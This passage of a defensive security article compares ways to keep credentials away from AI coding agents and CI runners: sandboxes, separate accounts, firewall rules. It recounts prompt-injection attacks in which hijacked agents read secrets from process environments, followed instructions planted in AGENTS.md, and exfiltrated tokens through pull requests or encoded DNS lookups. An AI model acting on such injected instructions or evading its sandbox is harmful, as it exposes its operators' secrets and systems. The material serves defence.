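GitHub had already designed stronger protection for a different product, Agentic Workflows. In March 2026, the month it paid Guan, it described that product's security and noted that an injected agent with a shell could find credentials in process data. The agent therefore runs in its own container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, while the tokens for the model and for GitHub stay in other containers. The agent also cannot write to GitHub directly. It queues its changes, and after it exits, separate checks limit their number and type and remove anything that looks like a secret.

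GitHub has changed Copilot itself more gradually. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of sandboxes that limit the access of shell commands started by Copilot to files, the network and the rest of the system. A sandbox that hides outside processes from the shell would block the method Guan used, but GitHub did not present this release as a fix for the problem he reported.

Another change makes it easier to give the agent secrets. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* announced a dedicated category of "Agents" secrets, sensibly kept separate from those for ordinary Actions workflows. But organisations can now share one secret with the agent across all their repositories, where previously they had to configure each repository separately. If a company shares its private package registry token this way, a prompt injection in an issue in any one of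 those repositories may be enough to expose it.

In August 2026 the security company Novee presented further attacks at Black Hat, a security conference. Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee had compromised Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in the vendors' own repositories, on default settings, and that each attack started from a single untrusted issue.

The attack on Google's Gemini CLI exploited almost the same flaw as the one in Copilot. Google had kept the credentials in a parent process and given the child process a cleaned copy of the environment, but the child could still read the parent's environment. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed how the tool decides what to trust when it runs without a person present. This change was large enough to break existing setups and was a much more serious response than the guardrail prompts.

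Anthropic issued several patches while Novee was reporting its findings, and eventually assigned a CVE. At one point it had removed most of the shell commands that its agent could run on GitHub. The researchers then had the agent read the environment of its own process through a file-reading method that was permitted. This supports Guan's doubts about blocking one command at a time. No arrangement of accounts can prevent this kind of theft either, because a process can always read the secrets it was given.

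OpenAI's workflow ran its Codex agent twice in the same working directory. The first run processed a stranger's text and had no access to tokens, but it could write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads as instructions. The second run had a GitHub token and followed the instructions in that file. OpenAI separated the two runs and documented the file as untrusted input.

### What a separate account would have stopped

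For Claude Code Security Review, a separate account alone would not have protected any secrets. The tool started the model's process with a copy of every variable in the workflow, including the GitHub token and any other secrets the maintainers had put there. A process keeps its environment when it changes user ID, unless the program that launches it clears the variables. A separate account combined with a filtered environment would have protected the GitHub token and everything else belonging to the workflow. The attacker could still have taken the Anthropic API key, which the agent needs to reach the model.

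The same holds for the Gemini API key that Guan obtained in April. Novee's August demonstration is different because a child process read from its parent. The kernel would have blocked that read if the child had run under its own account, with no way to become administrator.

Copilot's four credentials would also have been safe from the shell if it had run under a different account from the two processes that held them. Running all three processes under one dedicated account would not have protected the credentials. Even with separate accounts, the shell would still have had any secrets that the maintainers supplied for its commands, such as a registry token for installing private packages. It could also still have put files into pull requests, and a hijacked model could have used the MCP server's GitHub token by calling the server, without seeing the token.

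In the s1ngularity attack, a developer who installs the malicious package from their own account loses that account's credentials, however carefully the agent is confined. If the installation runs under an account reserved for builds, the malware gets what that account holds but can't open the developer's private files. A separate account would also have helped in the Mythos Preview incidents where the model inspected somebody else's process.

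Suppose the developer on the example host copies GitHub's approach and removes the model API key from the shell's environment. This protects neither the key nor the push token, because a hijacked agent can still read the key from the parent process, which belongs to the same account, and can open the token's file directly. With the firewall rule for the deployment role in place, the separate accounts protect the other four credentials as long as the developer starts the agent with a clean environment, not one inherited from dev's terminal, and doesn't install the project's packages from the dev account. A package like the malicious Nx would find the SSH key and the cloud profile there.

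Keeping the API key from the agent's own commands would require a fourth account, used only to run those commands. The push token would also have to move to a file that the new account cannot open, and the parent process would have to do the pushing. The parent would then be running Git in a directory where the commands can write, so it would need some protection against whatever they leave there.

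## OpenAI's Codex on Windows: separate accounts for an agent's commands

OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a similar arrangement on Windows. Its main program runs under the developer's account, while the commands the model chooses run under separate accounts that Codex creates. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the engineer David Wiesen explains why OpenAI adopted this design after a simpler one failed.

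When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Developers had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run anything without asking. OpenAI wanted the same default as on macOS and Linux, where commands can read almost any file, write only inside the workspace (the folder the developer is working in) and use the internet only with permission. OpenAI therefore built the sandbox mainly to limit damage and network access, not to hide the developer's files from the agent.

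### Windows features that did not fit

Windows has a built-in sandbox, AppContainer, which gives an app access only to the resources it has declared in advance. Wiesen considered it a real boundary, but a coding agent runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model chooses, so nobody can list beforehand the resources it will need.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It provides a stronger boundary and can run almost any software. However, Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and OpenAI would have had to connect them to the virtual machine. Home editions of Windows also lack Windows Sandbox.

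The third candidate was integrity levels. Windows assigns a level to each process and file, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher level than its own. OpenAI could have run commands at the low level and given the workspace the same level. But then every low-integrity process on the machine, including ones unrelated to Codex, could have written to the developer's source code.

### The first prototype

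OpenAI's own design used three other parts of Windows: security identifiers (SIDs), process tokens and access control lists. A SID identifies an account, much as a user ID does on Linux. Each process carries a token that lists its SIDs, and each file has an access control list that sets what each SID may do with it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no account and add it to these lists.

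The prototype invented a SID called "sandbox-write". Codex gave it permission to write to the workspace and to any other folders the developer had configured, but not to the .git, .codex and .agents folders inside them. Codex then started each command with a "write-restricted" token. When a process with such a token tries to write to a file, Windows makes two checks:

1. The account that the process runs under must have permission to write.
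2. At least one SID on a second, restricted list in the token must also have permission. This list contained sandbox-write, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone.

The developer's account can write to the whole home folder, so a command writing there could pass the first check. It would normally fail the second, because none of the three SIDs on the restricted list has permission to write outside the workspace. Windows doesn't apply the second check to reads, so commands could still open any file the developer could, including SSH keys and cloud profiles.

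The network limits were much weaker. Windows Firewall rules generally require administrator rights, which OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for, so the prototype set environment variables that directed programs to a proxy address where nothing was listening. It also made Git's SSH connections fail immediately and placed dummy versions of two SSH programs where the shell would find them before the real ones.

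These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables or open a connection itself. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and writes that it was not designed to withstand hostile code. GitHub's filter for Copilot had the same weakness.

### Why the firewall rule needed another account

Administrator rights alone would not have fixed the prototype. Windows Firewall cannot match the SIDs on a token's restricted list, so OpenAI could not write a rule for sandbox-write. A rule for Codex's main program would have missed the Git and Python processes that Codex started. A rule for Python would also have blocked the developer's own scripts, and blocking a port would have affected every program that used it.

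Windows Firewall can filter traffic by account, but the prototype ran its commands under the developer's account, so a rule blocking their traffic would have blocked the developer's too. OpenAI therefore gave the commands their own accounts, even though this required administrator approval. Codex now creates two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the first, and no such rule applies to the second.

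A separate setup program, which runs with administrator rights, prepares the machine:

1. It creates the sandbox-write SID and the two accounts, if they do not already exist.
2. It encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the accounts themselves cannot read them. Otherwise a command in the offline account might log in to the online one and avoid the firewall.
3. It creates the firewall rules, or checks that existing ones are correct.
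4. It gives the accounts permission to read folders that commands are likely to need.

Codex's main program runs as the developer, and Windows did not reliably let it start a process with another account's restricted token. To start a command, the main program therefore logs in as a sandbox account and starts a small program called the command runner. The runner creates a restricted version of its own token and starts the command with it. Codex needs administrator rights only during setup, whereas OpenSSH's monitor keeps root privileges for the whole connection.

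The redesign keeps both checks on writes, but the first now applies to the sandbox account. Without the second check, that account could write to any folder open to all logged-in users. The second check blocks many of those writes, but not writes to folders open to Everyone, because Everyone is on the restricted list. OpenAI's *Windows*, a page of the Codex documentation, tells developers to correct the permissions on such folders when Codex lists them in a warning.

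Some company computers do not allow programs to create accounts or firewall rules. On those machines Codex can fall back to the prototype's design, which OpenAI calls the "unelevated" sandbox and describes as weaker. A developer who relies on the separate accounts should check which sandbox Codex is using.

### What the sandbox accounts could read

By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile directory, the equivalent of a Linux home directory. The new accounts therefore began with no access to the developer's SSH keys or cloud profile. This protected the credentials, but OpenAI expected commands to be able to read whatever the developer could, so even simple ones failed.

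The setup program solved this by giving the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile directory, the Windows folder, and the main program folders. The accounts still limited writes and network access, but the agent's commands could again read any credential file covered by the grant.

The danger is greatest when a developer approves network access, for example to install a package. The command then runs under the online account, which the firewall rule doesn't cover. A malicious installation script could read a key from the profile and send it anywhere.

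In February 2026, OpenAI narrowed the grant with a change titled *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, which excluded ten folders in the profile, including those for SSH, Amazon and Azure credentials, Kubernetes and Docker. It did this partly to keep their contents secret and partly because the broad grant could interfere with the developer's own logins, since OpenSSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read.

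In April, according to the commit notes in *windows-sandbox-rs*, the setup program also stopped granting access to the profile directory itself, because permissions on a folder can pass down to everything inside it. The program also began reading the developer's SSH configuration to find credentials in unusual places. If the configuration names a key in a folder called .keys, for example, the program doesn't grant access to that folder either. Wiesen's article, which InfoQ (2026) covered in June, still lists the whole profile directory among the folders that the setup program grants access to.

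The setup still allows access to most of the profile, with exceptions, so it can miss credentials that OpenAI did not think of. The February list doesn't include AppData, where many Windows programs keep their settings and sometimes their tokens. A computer that ran an earlier version may still have the old permissions, so its owner should check those on the profile folder.

A developer can now reverse the default. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes "permission profiles", a beta feature that sets which files commands may read and write and which internet hosts they may reach. One example blocks reads everywhere except the workspace and a small set of system folders that common tools need. This suits credential isolation much better than allowing reads by default and listing exceptions, but it is more likely to break a command that needs an unexpected file.

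### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft has built separate accounts for agents into Windows 11 itself, with narrower access to files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace" in which each agent has its own account and Windows session. An agent can request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can also reach any folder open to all authenticated users. Newer preview versions prompt the user for consent by default and let the user set access to the six folders separately for each agent.

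SSH keys and cloud profiles normally sit outside those six folders, so an agent account cannot read them by default. It can, however, read new keys and certificates that browsers save to Downloads, and project files in Documents, where some developers keep configuration files with passwords.

The workspace was off by default and still a preview when Microsoft last updated that page in December 2025. A newer product that can give agents separate Windows accounts, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available on October 7, 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. MXC offers several kinds of isolation, and only its "session containers" use a separate account. The lighter "process containers" use AppContainer.

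Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview. In session mode, Windows creates a new user for the agent, and the program that starts the session must share each folder explicitly. MXC had much the same problem as Codex, because sharing a folder also shared everything beneath it. Microsoft had therefore added an emergency filter that dropped requests to share whole drives, the Windows folder or the folder containing all user profiles. The filter did not cover individual users' profiles, so a developer could still share one and expose the credentials in it.

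Holmwood also found that MXC ties its firewall rules for process containers to AppContainer's identity. Windows Firewall requires an identity that the sandboxed commands have and the developer's other programs do not. AppContainer would have provided one, so Codex needed a separate account only because OpenAI had rejected AppContainer.

In its preview documentation, Microsoft warned at the time against treating any MXC configuration as a security boundary. In September OpenAI nevertheless began adding MXC as an optional sandbox for Codex, according to the commit messages collected in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026). A setting to use MXC in preference to the existing sandbox was off by default. Commands run under MXC can also connect to services on the developer's machine, which could matter if one of those services holds credentials.

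### Sandboxes that keep the same account

On macOS and Linux, Codex runs commands under the developer's account and restricts the processes instead of using separate accounts, as Claude Code can also do. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that limits a process to a list of permitted actions. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that restricts a process's view of files, other processes and the network. Codex also filters system calls with seccomp. When the usual method is unavailable, it uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to files.

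The table shows the default limits on commands.

| Sandbox | Account | Reads | Writes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Windows, preferred version | Separate | Most of what the developer can read, except excluded folders | Workspace, except .git, .codex and .agents | Blocked by the firewall |
| Codex on Windows, fallback version | Developer's | Whatever the developer can read | Workspace, with the same exceptions | Discouraged by environment variables |
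| Codex on macOS and Linux | Developer's | Almost everything the developer can read | Workspace and temporary folders, with the same exceptions | Blocked |
| Claude Code on macOS and Linux, with the sandbox on | Developer's | Almost everything the developer can read | Working and temporary folders, except certain configuration files | Through a proxy that admits only approved hosts |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex on macOS and Linux. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that the default still lets commands read SSH keys and Amazon credentials. Commands also inherit the agent's environment variables, including any tokens in them. Developers can block particular files and variables, but Anthropic says there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so each developer has to write one.

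With these defaults, an injected command can often read a secret but has no easy way to send it out. The Copilot attacker got around a similar restriction by putting the stolen credentials in a pull request. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give an attacker a way to send out stolen data. Anthropic's proxy checks the host name that a program supplies but by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted host and connect to a different one.

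Claude Code's sandbox is also easier to leave than a separate account. It is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the developer has configured it to stop. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may request to run it again outside the sandbox. Its tools for reading and editing files always run outside the sandbox, as do MCP servers, so a rule that stops a shell command from opening a key does not apply to the file-reading tool.

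Codex's separate accounts are similarly limited because they cover only commands, while the main program keeps the developer's access. OpenAI applies other controls to MCP servers and to actions that the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox.

### Both approaches on the example host

The developer could apply either approach to the example host. In the first, they stop using the agent account and run Claude Code as dev, with the sandbox on and in its default settings. The agent's two credentials move to dev's account, while the build runner keeps its own.

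In the second, the agent's main program stays in the agent account but starts its commands in a fourth account, called **commands**. This follows Codex's Windows design, except that the main program does not share an account with the developer. A firewall rule blocks all network traffic from the **commands** account to other machines. The agent starts each command with a clean environment, and home directories are private.

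| Credential | Sandbox in dev's account | Separate commands account |
|---|---|---|
| dev's SSH key, in a file | Readable | Blocked |
| dev's SSH key, through ssh-agent | Usable unless an optional filter is installed | Blocked |
| dev's cloud profile | Readable | Blocked |
| agent's model API key | Inherited by commands | Blocked |
| agent's push token | Readable | Blocked |
| build's publishing token | Blocked | Blocked |
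| build's deployment role | Blocked unless the proxy admits the metadata service | Blocked by the firewall |

Separate accounts protect files well, which is the sandbox's weakest area. But they leave network access open until somebody adds a rule, and the sandbox is stronger there. A sandboxed command cannot connect directly to the metadata service, and Claude Code's proxy refuses host names that resolve only to local addresses.

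That protection depends on the permission settings. If the developer turns off all permission prompts, the proxy by default lets commands connect to unapproved hosts, so a command could try to contact the metadata service by its numeric address. The firewall rule that reserves the service for build would still block the request, because the proxy runs as dev.

If the developer runs the sandbox inside the agent account, the kernel stops even commands outside the sandbox from accessing dev's files, and the sandbox limits network access for commands inside it. The developer can also set Claude Code to block the push token's file and the API key's variable, so that sandboxed commands can't read either secret. Copilot's commands recovered withheld secrets by inspecting other processes, but bubblewrap normally hides those processes. The developer may therefore be able to protect the API key from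 commands without creating a fourth account.

The agent's own file-reading tool would need the same restrictions. It runs outside the sandbox with the agent account's rights, so a hijacked model could use it to read the push token. The Black Hat researchers exploited a similar gap in Anthropic's agent. A separate account for commands does not prevent this either, because the tool is part of the main program.

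### A network rule for one Linux account

A fourth account still has one advantage, a network limit that doesn't depend on the agent's settings. Linux's firewall can match outgoing traffic by the user ID of the process that opened the connection. The rule that reserves the metadata service for build already works this way. For commands, the administrator would reject all traffic to other machines, over IPv4 and IPv6, but allow connections within the machine so tests can start local servers. Only root can change these rules, so a hijacked command cannot remove them.

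The agent's main program also needs a way to start processes under the `commands` account. On Windows, Codex uses a stored password for this. On Linux, a sudo rule could let the `agent` account run programs as `commands` and as no other account. This would not make `agent` an administrator, because `commands` has fewer rights than `agent`.

A command might still leak data through a service that runs under another account. For example, many Linux systems have a local service that looks up internet addresses. If commands can use it, an attacker can encode a short secret in a host name, which the service sends out in its lookup. This traffic reaches the firewall under the service's account, so the administrator must also block commands from using the service.

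Extra user IDs can cause another gap. Linux systems often reserve a range of them for each account to use in containers, and a rule that covers only the account's own ID would not match a process running under one of these. The administrator should either include the whole range in the rule or not assign one to the account.

Blocking all network access isn't practical for the agent account, because the agent's main program must reach the model provider and the repository's host. Firewall rules normally match IP addresses, but large services change theirs and often share them with other customers. The administrator could instead let the agent account connect only to a local proxy that runs under another account and checks host names. A hijacked agent could still leak data through the repository's host, as Copilot did.

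Package installation also needs an exception, which Codex provides through its online account. The example host could have a second commands account for jobs that dev has approved. That account should have no access to private files, because code from newly downloaded packages would run there with an open network connection.

The sandbox and the extra account do not make the shared repository safe, because the agent's commands must be able to write there for the agent to do its job. OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive, because other users or programs may later run them outside the sandbox, as build does on the example host.

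## PyTorch and tj-actions: build runners that gave up their secrets

On the example host, the build runner's separate account protects its credentials from dev and agent. Every build job runs under that account, however, so it doesn't isolate jobs from one another. Attackers have exploited this kind of sharing on GitHub Actions, and have also used administrator rights inside a job to steal secrets that the job's other steps were using.

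### How a job receives its secrets

A job in GitHub Actions is a series of steps that run on one machine. GitHub supplies machines, and a project can also provide its own, called self-hosted runners. On a self-hosted runner, a program called the listener requests jobs from GitHub. GitHub holds each request open for up to 50 seconds, and the listener repeats it until a job arrives (Goller, 2025, *GitHub Actions Runner architecture*). The listener then starts a second program, the worker, and passes it the job.

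According to *Runner Authentication and Authorization*, a design note for GitHub's runner, the worker starts each action (a reusable step that other people may have written) as a separate process. These processes inherit the worker's user ID. An administrator who installs the runner as a service can choose its account, but by default the listener, the worker and every step of every job share that account.

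The runner also has a private key that identifies it to GitHub. On Linux, the key is in a file protected only by ordinary file permissions, so a job's steps can read it but other accounts cannot. GitLab's runners identify themselves with a token, and GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners* warns that a cloned runner could pick up jobs meant for the original.

The job's own secrets can be in several places at once. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that a secret may be in a step's environment, or in a script on disk if the workflow (the file that defines the jobs) inserts it directly into a command. The worker also decrypts the job's secrets in memory when the job runs. GitHub removes secrets that the workflow doesn't refer to, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can obtain the rest.

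Every job also receives a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN, which gives access to the project's repository and expires when the job ends. The project's settings determine whether the token can only read the repository or also write to it. In 2023, the standard step for downloading a repository left this token in a configuration file inside the downloaded copy until the job finished.

### PyTorch: waiting for the next job

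In the summer of 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan broke into the build runners of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Several of the runners were self-hosted machines that were reused from one job to the next.

The researchers got in through GitHub's default settings. Anyone can copy a public repository into a fork, edit the workflow files there and open a pull request. GitHub then ran the fork's version of the workflow, which could run on any self-hosted runner available to the project. A maintainer had to approve the run only if the author had never contributed before, so the researchers first corrected a typo in one of PyTorch's text files. Once a maintainer had accepted the correction, their later pull requests could run workflows without approval.

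Their next pull request installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program on three of PyTorch's machines and connected it to an organisation they controlled. The copy used the same servers as the original, so a firewall that allowed one would allow the other. It also kept running after the job ended.

The researchers' job came from a fork, so GitHub withheld the project's secrets from it. But the program it left behind was still running when PyTorch's trusted jobs started on the same machine. The researchers waited for a job whose GITHUB_TOKEN could write to the repository, then read the token from that job's downloaded copy of the repository. They had confirmed that they could use sudo, but they didn't need it for this theft. The program and the trusted job ran under the same account, so the kernel allowed the read.

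They used that token to delete the logs of their earlier jobs and add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. A malicious attacker could have offered users an altered download instead.

The researchers also used GITHUB_TOKEN to get secrets that were never on the compromised machines. A weekly workflow on GitHub's own machines used two personal access tokens, which authenticate as a GitHub user and remain valid after a job ends. GITHUB_TOKEN could not edit workflow files, but the weekly workflow called a script stored elsewhere in the repository. The researchers changed the script on their own branch and started the workflow from that branch, which gave them both personal access tokens.

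The two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, with administrative rights over several. In a similar attack, the researchers took Amazon cloud keys that allowed them to upload PyTorch releases. They also thought they could add code to PyTorch's main branch by proposing it from one automated account and approving it from another. They inferred this from how earlier pull requests had gone through, but didn't try it.

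GitHub had made the same mistake in the repository where it prepares the disk images for its own runners. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) describes how Khan broke into that repository in July 2023 and kept access for five days. GitHub paid him $20,000. On one Linux machine, he accidentally installed his program in the project's working directory, and the next build deleted it while cleaning up. If he had put it in the home directory as he intended, the clean-up would have missed it. GitLab's similar option to clean the build directory after each job has the same limitation.

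Projects can require a maintainer to approve every run from an outside contributor. This would have stopped the researchers' pull request from running automatically, but the maintainer still has to notice a malicious change. Destroying the runner after each job removes any program left waiting on it.

### tj-actions: reading the worker's memory

GitHub's standard hosted runners normally run each job in a new virtual machine. That didn't help in March 2025, when an attacker put malicious code into an action that projects were running inside their trusted jobs.

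The tj-actions/changed-files action lists the files that a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigation traced the attack to November 2024 and a vulnerable workflow at SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors. The attackers used build credentials stolen from SpotBugs to reach reviewdog, a project whose actions tj-actions used in its own builds. They altered a reviewdog action, and when tj-actions ran it, the build leaked a personal access token that could write to changed-files.

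The attackers first aimed at an open-source project belonging to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, but could not use its secrets or publish its packages. They then moved the version tags of changed-files to a malicious commit. A tag is a name for a version, and its owner can move it to a different commit. Projects that requested the action by tag therefore ran the malicious code without changing anything, while projects that specified the exact commit continued to get the old code.

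The malicious script extracted secrets from the worker's memory and printed them in the job's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. GitHub automatically hides secrets it recognises in logs, but encoding the secrets can defeat this, as it defeated the secret scanner in the Copilot attack.

Administrator rights made the memory accessible. Yama's default setting normally stops a step from reading the memory of the worker that started it. Root is exempt, and GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* states that its Linux and macOS virtual machines allow sudo without a password. Any step on such a machine can therefore become root and read all of the job's secrets, including those that the workflow passes only to other steps.

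Removing sudo would block this method, but a malicious step could still read scripts that contained secrets, or change a program that a later step would run with a secret in its environment. Running the steps under separate accounts would limit both attacks, provided that the accounts didn't share writable files.

Far fewer projects leaked secrets than used the action. The security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to it, as reported in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted individual runs and found signs of exploitation in 276 of the 1,104 during the attack. Outside researchers can normally check only public logs, so these counts probably miss private repositories, where fewer people could see any leaked secrets.

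Most of the leaked secrets were short-lived tokens that expired when the workflow finished. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told SC Magazine UK that an attacker would have had to use a leaked GITHUB_TOKEN during the run, and that nobody had seen the attackers pause a run to gain time. But the PyTorch researchers used their stolen tokens while jobs were running, and GitHub warns that an automated attack can do this in a fraction of a second. Expiry makes a leaked log less useful later, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is already on the machine.

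Other exposed secrets stayed valid for longer. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed access keys, personal access tokens, private RSA keys and tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Many such credentials work until someone revokes them.

### Rights that amount to root

Running jobs under separate accounts protects credentials only if trusted and untrusted jobs never share an account, as they did at PyTorch, and no untrusted job can become root. Administrators often let jobs become root unintentionally by granting them root-equivalent rights.

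Passwordless sudo is the easiest to recognise. If its rule covers all commands, any program running under the account can run any other program as root. Removing the password makes automation convenient, but it also lets a malicious script become root without a password.

Membership of the docker group has nearly the same effect. Docker manages containers through a background service that normally runs as root, and on a typical Linux installation members of the docker group can control that service through its socket. A member can have the service start a container with the host's whole disk attached, then act as root on that disk from inside the container. This gives access to every account's files, including the files that specify who may use sudo. Attaching host directories is an ordinary Docker feature, so this requires no flaw in Docker. CircleCI, another build service, describes giving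 jobs access to the Docker service as "equivalent to providing root access to the machine."

A container with the Docker socket mounted inside it can do the same. Projects often mount the socket so that a build inside a container can create other containers. The build's own container may hide most of the host's files, but the build can have the Docker service start a new container that exposes them. A job with the socket can also inspect running containers and execute commands in them, which exposes any secrets they hold.

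Running a container in Docker's "privileged" mode is another way to grant root. GitLab warns that this effectively disables the container's security mechanisms and could give a job full root access to the host.

Removing one of these rights does little if another remains. One security tool had an option to disable sudo on build runners, which would have been a sensible response to the tj-actions attack. But before version 2.12.0, a malicious job could regain administrator rights through Docker, according to sisaku-security's account of the flaw.

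Runners often need Docker for legitimate work. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* says that Docker must be installed for jobs that use container-based actions. GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps an agent and its tokens in separate containers. According to GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners*, a self-hosted runner for this product must also have sudo, and its account must either belong to the docker group or use a socket open to every account. Only root can set up the firewall that restricts the agent's network access.

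This arrangement can still protect credentials from an agent confined to its container. But the runner's account no longer protects the rest of the machine, and an ordinary build job on the same runner could take over the host. Opening the socket to every account would be worse, because programs unrelated to the runner could then become root too.

### GitLab's and GitHub's advice on running jobs on a host

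GitLab's "shell executor" runs a job's commands directly on the machine. GitLab warns that this poses high security risks to the host and its network, because jobs have the permissions of the runner's user and can steal code from other projects on the same server. It advises users to "use it only for running trusted builds."

That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a trusted project can still run a malicious dependency. GitLab also notes that any user with the Developer role on a project could compromise the machine that hosts its runner, intentionally or not. If jobs reuse a local copy of the repository to save time, anyone with access to that copy can add code that runs in other users' jobs.

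GitLab considers its Docker-based method safe when the containers are unprivileged, and recommends running the job inside as a non-root user. The runner program controls Docker, while the job gets only a container. This protection depends on keeping the Docker socket out of the container.

GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that self-hosted runners "can be persistently compromised by untrusted code in a workflow." GitHub recommends using them only with private repositories, and urges caution even then, because anyone who can read a private repository can generally fork it and open a pull request. It also advises administrators to consider what else the machine holds, such as SSH keys, and whether it can reach a cloud metadata service. The example host holds SSH keys and an agent's credentials and can reach a metadata service, so it is a poor place to run untrusted code.

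### Docker on the example host

Even without Docker, the build account is unsafe if it both tests pull requests and publishes releases. A malicious test can leave a process running that waits for the release job and reads the publishing token from that job's environment. The test can also take the deployment role's credentials immediately, because the firewall rule admits any process with build's user ID.

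The developer could run tests under a separate account, called **test**, which has no credentials worth stealing and no access to the metadata service. This requires a second runner, installed as a service under that account. The developer would also have to restrict the release runner to approved workflows on GitHub, because a fork's workflow can request either runner by its label, as the PyTorch attack demonstrated. The release job must not execute any files that the test account can write to.

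Giving either build or agent access to Docker would make the separation much less useful. The table applies only if the metadata firewall rule is in place, home directories are private and the repository contains no secrets. It covers only what an attacker can reach without first getting another account to run altered code.

| Who can control Docker | A malicious build job can reach | A hijacked agent can reach |
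|---|---|---|
| Neither account | Publishing token and deployment role | Model API key and push token |
| build | All six credentials | Model API key and push token |
| agent | Publishing token and deployment role | All six credentials |

A passphrase on dev's SSH key gives little protection here, because an attacker with root access can wait for dev to type it. The attacker can also remove the firewall rule and install a program that survives a restart.

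Giving `build` access to Docker is more dangerous than the table shows, because any test script that a hijacked agent has altered could gain root access when `build` runs it.

Giving the `agent` account Docker access is even more dangerous, because a single prompt injection could then give an attacker the whole machine, even if no build runs. The extra `commands` account can't safely have Docker access either. The agent can start programs as `commands`, so it would effectively have root, even though the sudo rule only lets it run programs as an ordinary account.

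If either program needs containers, the developer can use Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service under an ordinary account, so a process that controls the service gains that account's rights instead of root's. Each account needs its own service, because sharing one would again let a malicious build reach the agent's files. The developer should also check who can write to the main Docker socket, because an agent or build with write access can become root, and the developer would not see this by reviewing the sudo rules alone.

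## Git's ownership check: when one account runs code another account wrote

If the build account runs a script that a hijacked agent has altered, the agent can reach that account's credentials without Docker. In April 2022, Git's developers fixed a flaw of this kind in Git, the program most projects use to track versions of their code.

Git keeps a repository's settings in a hidden folder called .git. When someone runs Git, it looks for that folder in the current directory and then in each directory above it. Some settings name a program for Git to run, such as one that watches for changed files. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that another user on a shared machine could create a .git folder above the directory where the victim was working. Git would then use the attacker's settings and run the attacker's program with the victim's user ID.

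In *git v2.35.2 and friends for CVE-2022-24765*, Git's maintainer, Hamano (2022), gave the example of a scratch directory that every user can write to. Git could run there without the victim typing a command, because many developers have a terminal prompt that runs it automatically to show the state of the project, and some code editors run it when they open a folder. On Windows, users of one popular add-on were vulnerable as soon as they started PowerShell, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-24765* (2022).

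File permissions worked correctly throughout. The attacker wrote to a directory open to everyone, and the victim's own process trusted what it found there.

### The fix and its exceptions

Since version 2.35.2, Git stops searching for a repository when it reaches a directory that belongs to a different user. According to Git's *safe.adoc*, a page of the manual, Git won't read the settings of another user's repository or run its hooks, which are scripts that start automatically at points such as a commit. Users can list exceptions in a setting called safe.directory. Git ignores this setting inside the repository, so an untrusted repository's own settings cannot mark it as safe. An exception can cover one repository, everything below a directory or, with an asterisk, every repository on the machine.

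The new check stopped developers from using Git through sudo in their own repositories, because root did not own them. A later change made Git recognise the account that had called sudo. CVELogic's *Bypass of safe.directory protections in Git* describes a case the check missed, in which an attacker could create a repository inside a directory that belonged to the victim, such as a shared temporary directory owned by root. Git 2.37.1 fixed this.

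Suppose dev created the shared repository on the example host. Git refuses to work there for agent and build until each has an exception. The developer will almost certainly add both, since the accounts are supposed to share the repository and the manual gives shared repositories as a reason to add exceptions. A hijacked agent can then put a command in the repository's settings, and Git will run it as build. Git will also run it as dev, which needs no exception because Git checks who owns the repository, not who else can write to it.

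Giving each account its own clone of the repository is safer, because cloning copies the project's files and history but not its settings or hooks. However, a project can contain a folder that is itself a "bare" repository (one without working files) with its own settings. The build account owns its clone, so the ownership check passes, and Git will apply those settings if the build account runs it inside that folder. Setting safe.bareRepository to "explicit", which is not the default, prevents this.

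Separate clones keep the agent out of the build account's Git settings. They don't protect that account from the project's tests and build scripts, which it runs on purpose.

### Secrecy and integrity

A build runner that gives its publishing token to a test the agent wrote is a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who should not have that authority.

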